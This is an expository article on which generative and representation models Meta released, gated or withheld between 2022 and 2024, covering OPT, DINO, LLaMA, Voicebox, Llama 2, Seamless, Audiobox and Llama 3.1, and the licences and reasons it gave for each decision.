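# Which generative models Meta released, which it withheld, and the reasons it gave

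## Degrees of release, FAIR's early policy, and the DINO and V-JEPA vision models

Since 2022, Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has let anyone download some of its AI models and has withheld others. People download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Meta, change it and remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot recall the copies. "Open weights" means weights that the public can download, whatever uses the licence permits. The training data and code may stay private.

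Much of this work came out of FAIR, the fundamental AI research laboratory that the company founded in 2013. Meta calls its research policy "open science" and has used the phrase both when releasing models and when withholding them. That makes it hard to tell whether Meta ever had a rule of openness or decided model by model from the beginning. It is also hard to tell because people use "open" for anything from a published paper to a complete set of weights, code and data.

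### Degrees of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open.

Solaiman puts DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen at the closed end of that scale, because nobody outside the companies could use them. A model is still closed if its developer only publishes a paper about it, however detailed. Samples add little, since the developer picks them. A demo lets outsiders try the model, but only while the developer keeps it running. Meta took down the demo of Galactica, one of its language models, within three days, after members of the public pointed to risks such as disinformation.

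A downloadable system is not fully open if the developer holds something back, typically the training data. EleutherAI, a decentralized research collective, released its language models GPT-J and GPT-Neo with their training dataset, and Solaiman counts them as fully open.

Gating, which means giving access only to approved people, is a separate choice in this scheme. A developer can gate a hosted model or a downloadable one. Gating is weak for downloads because an approved user can send the files to someone else, but Solaiman still thinks it has some value as a barrier.

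Solaiman lists licences among the legal controls, not as a level in the scheme, and warns that they are hard to enforce once people have the files. Because Meta has often released the weights and varied only the terms, the scale below splits the downloadable level by licence.

| Degree of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description of the model | Gopher |
| Samples or demo | Chosen outputs, or a page on which to try the model | Galactica's demo, before Meta withdrew it |
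| Gated access | Weights, for applicants whom the developer approves | OPT-175B |
| Research-only weights | Weights to download, with no commercial use | The smaller OPT models |
| Company licence | Weights to download, on conditions the developer wrote | DINOv3 |
| Permissive licence | Weights for nearly any use; most open when code and data come too | DINOv2 since August 2023, without its training images |

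### "Open science" in 2022: the case of OPT-175B

By the spring of 2022 Meta was writing about open science as a settled commitment. The clearest statement from that period is Meta AI's announcement of 3 May 2022, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Meta built OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The announcement described the release as "in line with Meta AI's commitment to open science". It also set a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and listed the kinds of people who could have access.

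So Meta saw no conflict between open science and a restricted release. It did not define "open science" in the post, but it cited the Image Similarity Challenge, the Deepfake Detection Challenge and the Hateful Memes Challenge as examples of earlier "open-science initiatives". All three were contests for outside researchers, not releases of a flagship model's weights.

Meta had released weights before. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) mention in *OPT*, the technical paper on the model, that Meta AI released language models in 2021, with up to 13 billion parameters in the ordinary dense design and up to 1.1 trillion in a sparse design, which uses only part of the network for each word. By early 2022, then, Meta's openness included papers, contests, code and many weights, but the company's past releases were not a promise to do the same with every model.

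OPT was a mixed release. Zhang and colleagues announced that everyone could have the models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, while the 175-billion model would be available on request. Meta at first offered downloads only up to 30 billion, with the 66-billion model to follow "soon". Hugging Face's *OPT* page now offers that model for direct download. People in academia, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories could apply for the largest model. Meta also published its training code and the team's logbook, a day-by-day record of crashes and restarts, which companies rarely share. It did not distribute the assembled training data, although the five datasets behind it were already public.

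One licence covered every size of OPT model. It allows only non-commercial research, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB's entry *OPT-175B License 2022*. It prohibits using the models for military or nuclear purposes, surveillance, or biometric processing, and Meta can end the licence at any time by giving notice.

Meta limited access to the largest model. In late July, Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access and that Meta had granted it to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. Meta had thus granted roughly one in seven requests, though it was still widening access in stages. It prioritized applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan, and staff checked each request by hand.

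Zhang and colleagues argued for releasing OPT-175B because outsiders cannot study bias or toxicity in a model they cannot inspect, and because sharing one trained model saves others the energy of training their own. They put OPT-175B's emissions at 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against an estimated 500 for GPT-3. To justify limiting access, they cited their own tests, in which OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They chose not to add mitigations because they aimed to replicate GPT-3, and they judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They intended the non-commercial licence to keep attention on measuring the model's faults before businesses built on it.

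This position is coherent, but the worry about misuse also applied to the 66-billion-parameter model, for which Meta relied on the licence alone. In their discussion of the release, Zhang and colleagues gave no reason for restricting access to the 175-billion model but not the 66-billion one. OPT's release was still generous by the standards of the time. Solaiman found that large companies had been moving towards closed releases since 2019, and cited OPT-175B as an open initiative from such a company.

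### Models that make content and models that describe it

OPT is a generative model that produces text. Other generative models produce images, video or sound. A representation model instead takes in an image or a video and returns lists of numbers, often called features. Two pictures of oak trees should get similar numbers, and so should two pictures of the same chair from different angles. A small program can then learn to use these features to sort photographs, trace the outline of an object or estimate how far away things are.

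DINO is Meta's main family of such models for still images. The models learn by self-supervision, meaning they train on pictures without human-written captions or labels. Announcing the second version, Meta AI (2023) stressed that simple classifiers could use its features directly, without retraining the model for each task. One early use was mapping forests tree by tree with the World Resources Institute.

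V-JEPA applies a related idea to video and comes closer to being a generative model. During training, it predicts the features of hidden parts of a clip. Unlike a video generator, it doesn't have to produce the missing pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact flutter of leaves. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

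Meta trained the successor, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. According to the survey, it reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognizing motion. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that about 62 hours of robot recordings were enough to turn the model into a planner for robot arms, V-JEPA 2-AC. To choose a movement, the planner looks for actions that lead towards a given goal by predicting how the scene's features will change, without needing to draw the future scene.

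The distinction matters for release because the best-documented harms of open visual models come from what they produce. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed the evidence with colleagues and summarized it in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*. They found very little sign that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did, but they found that open image and voice generators did. People had widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. When users of a closed Microsoft model made such images of Taylor Swift, Microsoft could fix the model quickly, but nobody can fix weights already on thousands of private machines.

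A representation model such as DINOv2 outputs vectors, so it cannot make a fake video of a politician by itself. Such models can still do harm. Features that pick out trees can also help pick out people, and the OPT licence forbids surveillance and biometric uses. Fairness is another concern. Meta tested DINOv2 on photographs of people at work and found that it recognized nurses better when they looked stereotypically female, by 16.9 percentage points. But impersonation and fake media, the most obvious dangers of a voice or video generator, hardly arise. If Meta weighed risk before releasing weights, one would expect it to be most relaxed about the DINO family.

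### The DINO licences, 2021 to 2025

Meta says it open-sourced the first DINO in 2021. It released DINOv2 on 17 April 2023 and again described this as "open-sourcing" the model. It shared the training code and the weights for several sizes, from small versions up to the full model of 1.1 billion parameters. Its list of shared materials did not include the 142 million training images, which the team had selected from 1.2 billion.

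The word "open-sourcing" was loose here, because the licence was CC-BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use, which open source in the usual software sense permits. On 31 August 2023 Meta moved DINOv2 to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. It explained the change in Meta AI's *Evaluating the fairness of computer vision models* (2023), describing the April version as an early "research preview" while the company worked towards a more permissive licence. The label on one of the model's download pages changed from CC-BY-NC 4.0 to Apache 2.0 on 6 September (Hugging Face, 2023).

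Meta was frank that its reasons for the change were partly self-interested. After the first DINO came out, outside researchers built and released an improved method called iBOT, and Meta's team used what it learned from iBOT to make DINOv2. On this account, openness is an efficient way to work as well as an ideal. The company also hoped that a licence that allowed commercial use would lead more people to try new applications and report vulnerabilities.

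DINOv3 came out on 14 August 2025 and was far larger, with 7 billion parameters and 1.7 billion training images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) describes a new technique, Gram anchoring, that stops the features for individual parts of an image from getting worse during long training runs. In one region of Kenya, the average error in measuring tree canopy height fell from 4.1 metres with DINOv2 to 1.2 metres with DINOv3.

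This time Meta wrote its own licence instead of using Apache 2.0. In its announcement, *DINOv3* (2025), Meta AI offered the code and weights under "a commercial license" to "help drive innovation" in computer vision. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) lets anyone, including businesses, use, change and share the model free of charge, but they must share it under the same terms. It bans military, nuclear and espionage uses, as well as work on guns or illegal weapons. Researchers who publish results must acknowledge the model. Meta can also amend the terms, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts the new version. Apache 2.0 has none of these limits on use and does not let Meta change the terms in this way.

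The first version of the license also required anyone who redistributed the model to display "Built with DINOv3" on a website or in the documentation. Meta dropped this requirement five days later, in the 19 August version of its *DINOv3 License* (2025), but kept the main conditions. Meta explained in the announcement why it was sharing DINOv3, but not why it had given up Apache 2.0.

The DINO models stayed available over four years, while their license terms loosened and then tightened. DINOv2 went from a research-only license to a permissive one within five months, and DINOv3's license was more restrictive than the permissive one but less so than the research-only one.

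### Three readings of "open science"

Meta's phrase could mean any of three promises. An unconditional promise would be to release the weights of every model Meta announces, and a single withheld model would refute it. A selective promise would be to release weights unless Meta has a reason not to. Meta could then withhold some models, but it should give a reason for each at the time and treat similar models alike. Otherwise this reading would fit any pattern of releases. The weakest promise would cover only papers. Meta could keep it while withholding every model, so this reading could be refuted only by Meta's own statements, not by a list of its releases.

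OPT-175B already fits poorly with the unconditional promise, at least if release means release to anyone. A defender could reply that serious researchers were able to apply for access, and that the aim was to serve science. The DINO family provides little evidence about which of the three policies Meta followed, because a company with any of them might have released models that carry so little risk of being used to make fakes. Models that produce pictures, voices and video, starting with Make-A-Video in September 2022, are harder cases.

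## September 2022 to July 2023: Make-A-Video, LLaMA, Voicebox and Llama 2

### Make-A-Video

Meta announced Make-A-Video on 29 September 2022, almost five months after OPT-175B. The system turns a line of text, such as "a teddy bear painting a portrait", into a silent clip about five seconds long. It can also animate a still photograph.

Video generators were hard to train because the web holds billions of captioned pictures but far fewer captioned videos. To avoid needing captioned videos, Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022), in *Make-A-Video*, first trained an image generator on captioned pictures, so that it learned what things look like and what people call them. They then added layers that connect one frame with the next and continued the training on video without captions, from which the system learned how things move, such as how waves roll or how a dog runs. Before this second stage,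 the system can only make 16 separate pictures, each of which fits the text but doesn't follow from the one before. Further networks add frames in between and enlarge the picture from 64 pixels square to 768.

All the training data came from public collections that anyone could download: 2.3 billion captioned images from LAION-5B, and about 20 million clips from the research datasets WebVid-10M and HD-VILA-100M. Singer and colleagues removed images that a filter marked as unsafe for work, captions with toxic words, and images that probably carried a watermark, but they didn't apply the watermark rule to the videos. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, found that all 10.7 million WebVid clips came from the stock agency Shutterstock, apparently as its free watermarked previews. The HD-VILA clips came from YouTube. According to The Decoder's *Meta's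 "Make-a-Video" turns texts into short videos* (2022), Willison and the writer Andy Baio assumed that the people who made the videos had not agreed to this use.

In its announcement of Make-A-Video, Meta (2022) cited its "continued commitment to open science" and offered a research paper and a planned demo, but not the weights. It also shared some sample clips, but according to Popular Science's *Meta is pivoting to video with its new AI generator*, only researchers at Meta could use the system. Engadget mistakenly reported that Meta was releasing Make-A-Video "as an open-source project", and quoted Meta's line about "openly sharing this generative AI research and results", which made the mistake an easy one.

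Meta seems never to have released the demo. When Meta presented its later video model, Movie Gen, Creative Bloq's *I regret mocking Meta's AI video efforts* said that Make-A-Video "never saw a public release". In August 2026, visitors to Meta's project page could still only register interest in "any future releases".

Meta wrote on its *Make-A-Video* page that it hoped to make the technology public eventually but would keep testing it so that each step of release was "safe and intentional". In Hyperallergic's *Meta Launched an AI Video Generator, and It's Creepy*, a Meta representative said that people might use the system for disinformation and that Meta therefore put a watermark on every clip. Anyone with the weights could probably generate clips without the watermark. This would have been a good reason to withhold the weights, but Meta did not give that reason explicitly.

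Singer and colleagues argued that others could reproduce Make-A-Video because it was trained on public data. But reproducing a model takes much more work than downloading it, and their own tests depended on what other developers had made available. They could run CogVideo, an earlier generator that had been released, on 300 prompts of their choice, and human raters preferred the quality of Make-A-Video's clips about three times out of four. For VDM, they had only 28 clips from a website, and they warned that its makers might have picked the best ones. Outsiders who wanted to study Make-A-Video likewise had only the clips Meta chose to publish.

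Make-A-Video is enough to rule out the unconditional reading of "open science". The two weaker readings survive.

### LLaMA and the leak

Meta did share the weights of its next prominent generative model, a language model called LLaMA, with outsiders. It wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model as part of its "commitment to open science". In practice, it granted researchers access case by case, under a non-commercial licence. It said the licence was meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", the same phrase it had used for OPT.

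Anyone could download the OPT model with 30 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply even for the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion. Meta did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that LLaMA was much stronger for its size. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on its successor, counted LLaMA among the public models that matched GPT-3.

LLaMA leaked a week after its release. According to CyberScoop, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on Friday 3 March, and copies soon spread through torrents, a way of sharing files that needs no central server. Someone also asked Meta, through its code repository, to add the torrent link to the official page. The following Monday, according to Nellis (2023) of Reuters, Meta said it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers. It acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent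 the approval process" but still thought its strategy balanced "responsibility and openness".

Three months later, on 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. They accepted that open models help researchers find faults and keep a few firms from dominating the field. But they argued that Meta should have expected the leak, given how little it had done to prevent one, and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They also thought Meta had done little to make the model refuse harmful requests. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, LLaMA complied and ChatGPT refused.

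The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered letting people use the model on its own servers instead. In their sixth question, they asked whether Meta had any policy or guidelines for when a model should not be available to the public. They wanted answers by 15 June.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter when VentureBeat asked, but told staff at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, was among the outside experts who took Meta's side. He thought the risk acceptable because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He also pointed out that an institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a better model than LLaMA, so LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of such systems.

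That is a fair answer about the harm LLaMA itself was likely to do, but it doesn't address the senators' point about Meta's procedure, because in February Meta could not have counted on Falcon's release. The leak also confirmed Solaiman's warnings that gated access and licences can do little once people have the files.

Meta responded by easing restrictions on access to its text model and withholding the weights of its speech model, Voicebox. Later in June, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta was preparing a commercial version of LLaMA. By then Meta had also announced Voicebox, which was not available outside the company.

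### Voicebox

That model was Voicebox, which Meta announced on 16 June 2023, ten days after the senators' letter. It learned several tasks from one exercise, speech infilling. Le, Vyas and colleagues report in *Voicebox* that they hid at least 70% of the sound in audiobook recordings and trained the model to fill the gap using the full transcript and the remaining sound. To do this well, the model has to produce the right words. It also has to match the speaker's voice, pace and mood and the noise of the room, which it learned to do without anyone labelling those qualities.

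A user can turn the exercise into an imitation of a voice:

1. The user supplies a short clip of someone speaking, a transcript of the clip, and the new words.
2. The software treats all of this as one long recording whose second part is missing.
3. A small model estimates how long each sound in the new words should last.
4. The main model starts from random noise and shapes it, step by step, into speech that could plausibly continue the clip. Fewer than ten steps can be enough.

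Voicebox can imitate a voice from a two-second clip without being retrained on that voice, even if the speaker was not in the training data. It has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of audiobooks how voices differ, so it needs the clip only to identify which kind of voice to continue. Le and colleagues found that the likeness improves quickly as the clip gets longer and then levels off. With about two seconds of audio, Voicebox matched the speaker's voice as closely as VALL-E, Microsoft's competing model, did with three.

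With three-second voice samples for both models, Voicebox clearly outperformed VALL-E. Speech-recognition software got 1.9% of Voicebox's words wrong and 5.9% of VALL-E's. It got 2.2% wrong in the real recordings, so Voicebox's speech was at least as clear to the software as a human reader's. On a measure of how closely the output matches the voice in the sample, Voicebox scored 0.681 and VALL-E 0.580. But human listeners rated Voicebox's likeness to the speaker at 3.71 out of 5, below the 4.01 they gave to genuine recordings of the same person.

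Meta wrote in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), its announcement for researchers, that it would not release the model or the code "at this time" because of "the potential risks of misuse". It spoke of balancing openness with responsibility, and shared audio samples and the paper. Le and colleagues were slightly more precise, attributing the danger to a model's ability to generate speech "in the style of arbitrary users". In the newsroom version for general readers, also called *Introducing Voicebox*, Meta did not mention the decision or the possibility of misuse.

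This refusal was plainer than the one for Make-A-Video. Meta gave a reason on the day of the announcement, in the same sentence as the decision, and did not promise a demo. The words "at this time" allowed for a later release, but Meta did not commit to one or name a condition for it.

Meta also offered a safeguard, a classifier that it called "highly effective" at telling real speech from Voicebox's. Le and colleagues reported 100% accuracy, but acknowledged that the classifier was probably detecting traces left by Voicebox's vocoder, a program that turns a compact description of speech into audible sound. When they put the genuine recordings through the same vocoder, accuracy fell to 91% for clips in which Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech, and to 70% for clips in which it had generated 30%, compared with 50% for guessing.

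This weakness is a problem because a forger might want to change only a few words in a real recording. Le and colleagues thought the drop at lower percentages came mainly from their simple method, which averaged scores over the whole clip, and that a better design could fix it. The reported tests also don't cover a forger who uses a different vocoder, which might leave other traces.

### What did withholding Voicebox prevent?

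Meta withheld Voicebox's weights and code but published the method in detail. The paper gives the size and number of layers, the training steps, the learning rate, and the amount and kind of data. The main model has 330 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for OPT-175B. Within three days of the announcement, outside programmers had posted an implementation of the design, Speechify's *Voicebox*.

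An implementation, however, is the program without the weights, so anyone who wants a working voice cloner has to collect and transcribe many recordings and pay for the training. Meta trained the English version on 60,000 hours of recordings. In a smaller test, Le and colleagues found that a model trained on 60 hours produced clear speech that hardly resembled the target voice, scoring 0.151 on the likeness scale, while one trained on 6,000 hours scored 0.573.

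A well-funded laboratory could overcome these obstacles. Meta had done something similar when Le and colleagues built their own version of VALL-E to compare the two models' speed. So the decision probably did little to stop a capable company or government. It did deny a ready-made tool to the far larger number of people who could run a downloaded program but not train one, and ordinary voice fraud is more likely to come from them. The Princeton researchers' finding on open voice generators gives that concern some support.

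Withholding Voicebox also left Meta free to release it later, whereas a release could not have been undone. But it meant that researchers could not look for flaws in the model or test detectors on new output. It also kept the model from people who had lost their voices to illness, a group Meta had said might benefit from it.

### Speech, music and the imitation of a person

Meta did release other audio models in those months. On 22 May 2023 it announced the Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project, which expanded its speech technology from about 100 languages to more than 1,000 and included downloadable models that read text aloud. In June it released MusicGen, which generates music from a written description. Meta published the weights of both under CC-BY-NC, the non-commercial licence that DINOv2 also had at the time.

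Meta released MMS, so it had no general objection to releasing models that generate speech. But an MMS model reads in a voice it learned in training, and the user cannot give it a recording of another person's voice to copy. MusicGen can follow a tune the user supplies, but it doesn't produce convincing singing. Of the three, only Voicebox could generate new speech in a chosen person's voice, and Le and colleagues singled out that ability as risky. Concern about imitating particular people therefore explains Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox better than a distinction between speech and other media does.

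This rule is an inference, since Meta did not state it. Voicebox was also strikingly capable, and three cases are too few to show whether Meta was worried about imitation or about how capable the model was. Make-A-Video fits the rule only loosely, because although it could animate someone's photograph, the danger Meta named was disinformation in general. LLaMA could write messages impersonating someone's son, yet Meta gave it to researchers and then prepared a commercial successor. All these cases would fit a wider rule that Meta was more cautious with output people might mistake for a genuine recording.

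### Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to the general public for research and commercial use. Touvron and colleagues describe models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version trained to converse and refuse dangerous requests. Developers still had to request the download, but Meta no longer limited it to researchers.

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2, which included a list of prohibited uses. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out also had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. This limit affected only a few of the largest technology companies. A commercial motive seems more likely than a safety one, because a small group of criminals would fall far below the limit. Meta gave a different account in public. In its written response to the UK's AI Safety Summit that October,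 Meta (2023) described the terms as a "bespoke commercial licence" and said that it did not want to restrict users unduly but did want them to act responsibly.

Five months earlier, Meta had presented a non-commercial licence as a way to prevent misuse. Its safety work was part of what had changed. Touvron and colleagues trained the chat models on safety examples and had people attack them with trick questions (red teaming). Human raters then checked the answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. The researchers tested only in English and warned that the tests could not cover every situation. But this work doesn't fully explain the new licence, because Meta released the base models on the same terms without the refusal training it gave the chat models.

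Meta argued more broadly that openness makes AI safer. It wrote in the summit response that thousands of outside contributors can find risks faster and help fix them. Touvron and colleagues also argued, as the OPT team had, that release would save energy, because other companies would not need to repeat the 3.3 million hours of processor time used to train the whole family.

The safety argument has some force, because outsiders can examine downloadable weights in ways that a chat window doesn't permit. But finding a flaw helps less when nobody can correct the copies already in circulation, and much then depends on the businesses that build on the model. *Responsible Use* (2023), a commentary from the US think tank New America, called Meta's guide for these developers thoughtful but too vague, and said that even well-meaning teams might struggle to follow it. The safety argument would also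 have favored releasing Voicebox, which Meta withheld, so Meta must have believed that for some models the danger of misuse outweighs the benefit of outside scrutiny.

Meta held back one of the four Llama 2 sizes, a model with 34 billion parameters. It published the model's test results but not its weights, even though the model had taken almost a third of the family's training time. In a footnote to the paper, Meta attributed the delay to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". The delay covered both the basic and the chat version. Size cannot have been the reason, because Meta released the 70-billion-parameter model immediately.

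This refusal fits the selective reading of "open science" better than any other in this period. Meta gave a specific reason at the time of release, which implied that more testing would resolve the problem. Touvron and colleagues similarly wrote, as a general principle, that the open release of language models benefits society "when done safely".

By October Meta had put its selective policy in writing, telling the UK government in the summit response that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences" before praising openness for those that are. In the same document it promised to protect the unreleased weights of its most advanced models as "core intellectual property", which serves a business purpose as well as security. Meta did not explain in that passage how it decided which models were appropriate, although the senators had asked for such guidelines in June.

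## Late 2023 and 2024: Seamless, Audiobox, Llama 3.1 and Movie Gen

On 30 November 2023, Meta announced two speech systems, Seamless and Audiobox, which offer the closest comparison between a model it shared widely and one it restricted. Both could reproduce a real person's way of speaking, and Meta appealed to open science for both, but it gave outsiders much more of Seamless than of Audiobox.

### What Meta released of each

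Seamless is a family of four translation models. SeamlessM4T v2 handles speech and text in nearly 100 languages, and SeamlessStreaming starts translating while the speaker is still talking. SeamlessExpressive keeps the speaker's tone, pace, pauses and vocal style. The fourth model, also called Seamless, combines streaming with expressive translation. Meta said in *Introducing a suite of AI language translation models that preserve expression* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing all four models" in keeping with its "approach to open science".

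Audiobox was the successor to Voicebox, the voice imitator that Meta had withheld in June. It kept Voicebox's method of filling gaps in recordings and added control through written descriptions (Vyas, Shi and colleagues, *Audiobox*, 2023). A user can describe a new voice in words, or supply a clip of a real one and make it sound sad or as if it were in a cathedral. Meta reported in its own *Audiobox* (2023) that the model beat Voicebox by over 30% at matching the style of varied speech, the ability that had worried Meta's researchers.

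Meta offered Audiobox's weights under a research-only licence to "hand-selected" researchers and institutions with a record in speech research. It said this honoured its "ongoing commitment to open science", and that "access must be shared in the right way". It also offered up to ten grants of up to $50,000 each for work on the safety and ethics of such systems, according to Maginative's *Meta Launches Audiobox Demo Website and Announces Grant Program*. When VentureBeat asked why Audiobox was not open source, a Meta spokesperson described these plans but did not explain why Meta was not releasing it more widely.

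Meta released the paper and a demo to the general public on 11 December. Visitors could type a sentence and hear it in their own voice. To add a voice, they had to read a prompt aloud within 50 seconds, and the prompt kept changing, which made it hard to use a recording of somebody else. Meta barred commercial use of the demo and did not offer it to people in Illinois and Texas, where, according to VentureBeat, state law prohibits this kind of audio collection. By February 2026 Meta had taken the demo down.

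The terms for Seamless varied within the family:

| Model | Who could get the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T v2 | Anyone | CC-BY-NC 4.0, no commercial use |
| SeamlessStreaming | Anyone | CC-BY-NC 4.0, no commercial use |
| SeamlessExpressive | People whose request Meta approved | Seamless licence, non-commercial research only |
| Seamless (combined) | The same people, since it needs a part of SeamlessExpressive | Seamless licence, non-commercial research only |
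| Audiobox | Researchers whom Meta selected | Research-only |

"Publicly releasing" was a loose description of SeamlessExpressive, as it had been of LLaMA. The project's instructions, in a copy on DagsHub, told people to fill in a request form and wait for an email with download links. In June 2024 a Meta employee proposed similar approval fields for the model's Hugging Face page (samuelselvan, 2024, *Gated fields for approval request*). As far as the instructions show, though, applicants did not need a record in speech research. Meta's *Seamless Licensing Agreement* (2023) also let them modify the model and pass it on under the same terms.

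### Why SeamlessExpressive went further than Audiobox

Meta did not explain the difference. It must have known that SeamlessExpressive could do harm, because Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Seamless* that criminals could use their models for deepfakes or for voice phishing, in which a caller impersonates someone to get money or personal information.

The most likely explanation is that SeamlessExpressive gives a forger less control over the words. It translates a recording, so both the voice and the message come from the person who spoke. To fake a politician's confession in English, a forger would need a recording of the politician confessing in another language. With Audiobox, the forger would need only a short clip of the politician's voice and a typed confession.

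This protection is weaker against people who can program. The last stage of SeamlessExpressive turns the translation into sound and takes the vocal style from the source recording. Someone with the weights might be able to give that stage one person's words and another person's voice.

Meta used a watermark in both systems, so the watermark does not explain the difference either. It did address a weakness of the Voicebox classifier, which had struggled when only a small part of a recording was fake. Barrault and colleagues trained two networks together, one that adds a faint signal to the sound and one that looks for that signal at every instant of the clip. During training they often deleted about half of the signal, and they distorted the sound with echo, noise or a change of speed, so that the detector learned to find what was left.

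Even in the hardest version of the Voicebox test, the watermark detector made no mistakes. When only one second of a ten-second clip was artificial, it also located that second almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 for a rival method, WavMark. Vyas and colleagues tried the same watermark on Audiobox's output and found at most 0.1% false alarms and 0.3% misses, even after edits.

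But these tests are relevant only if the forger leaves the watermark in, which is a fair assumption for a demo on Meta's servers but not for downloaded software. Meta pointed out that the watermarking network is separate from the translator, so developers can retrain the translator without affecting it. It also conceded that somebody could retrain the watermarking network to stop adding the watermark. The Seamless licence forbids users to remove Meta's protections, but that will not stop a fraudster. In this respect, SeamlessExpressive was the riskier of the two releases if its weights reached the wrong people.

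Meta may also have seen more benefit in translation than in Audiobox's main uses, such as narration and sound effects, which were less pressing. Barrault and colleagues interviewed 34 immigrants in the United States who spoke Mandarin or Spanish and had limited English. Twenty-nine of them associated natural translation with keeping a speaker's expression and vocal style, and some feared that sarcasm would be misunderstood in a flat translation.

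The Seamless paper names impersonation as a danger but reports no test for it. Meta had people attack SeamlessExpressive 1,168 times and counted 185 failures in speech. The failure categories were mostly translation errors, such as added insults, wrong numbers and reversed meanings, and none covered impersonation. Meta may have been right to release the model more widely, but it did not publish the evidence that would show this.

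### Llama 3.1 and the argument for open source

Meta was becoming more open with its text models. On 23 July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and presented the largest as the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones. Meta kept its own licence, including the limit on use by the largest companies, but now allowed developers to use Llama's output to improve other models.

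Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, comparing AI with operating systems. He argued that Linux, which was open, had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that companies sold because it was cheap and many people improved it. He thought developers would likewise want AI models they could train on their own data, without sending that data to a supplier who might later change the price or the rules. He said running the 405-billion-parameter model cost roughly half as much as running a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

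He said openly that releasing Llama served Meta's own interests. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He thought giving Llama away would do Meta little harm, because rivals would soon match any single model and Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. He also expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper and better. Meta, he said, had already saved billions of dollars after sharing its designs for servers and data centres.

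Observers had inferred some of this before he wrote the essay. In early 2024 David Evan Harris, a former manager of responsible AI research at Meta, said that openness "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta" (Nover, in *Why Meta opened up*). Nover also suggested that openness helped Meta hire academics, who are used to publishing their work. The essay supports much of what Harris said, but the point about hiring remains an inference.

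Zuckerberg repeated Meta's safety argument about outside scrutiny, but applied it only to accidental harm. For deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off criminals. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

The point about computing power is most persuasive for attacks on computer networks, where a bank can run its own defensive software. It is much less persuasive for voice fraud, because someone who gets a call in a relative's voice has no institution on the line to check it. So one could accept the essay's case for Llama and still think Meta was right to restrict Audiobox, though Zuckerberg did not make that distinction himself.

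Zuckerberg had been more guarded three months earlier. On 18 April 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta was releasing Llama 3 "as open source for the dev community" (Zuckerberg and Patel (2024), in *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3, $10B Models, Caesar Augustus*). He said he strongly favoured openness but had not committed to releasing everything Meta made. If a model developed a different kind of capability and releasing it seemed irresponsible, he said, Meta would withhold it.

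Zuckerberg also described an economic limit on what Meta would release in the interview. Meta shares much of its infrastructure but not Instagram's code, and he thought the decision to release a model would be harder if the model became the product itself. He did not think that had happened yet.

In these remarks, Zuckerberg described a selective policy more plainly than Meta had in its announcements. But they were vague enough to fit almost any decision, because he did not say which abilities would count or who would judge. In the July essay, he said Meta was committed to open-source AI and left out the exceptions, so someone who had read only the essay could easily have taken it for a promise about every model.

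### Chameleon and the European Union

Two partial releases from the same months show Meta restricting models for quite different reasons.

Chameleon, from FAIR, treats words and pieces of images as one sequence, so a single model can read and produce both. In June 2024 Meta released versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters under a research-only licence. These versions accepted both text and images as input but produced only text. Meta said that risks remained despite its precautions, and that it was not releasing the image generator at that time.

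In July 2024 Meta also said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the European Union, because it found the regulatory environment there too unpredictable. When Llama 3.2 came out in September, the licence for the two versions that could read images excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those versions, and the text-only versions remained available in the EU.

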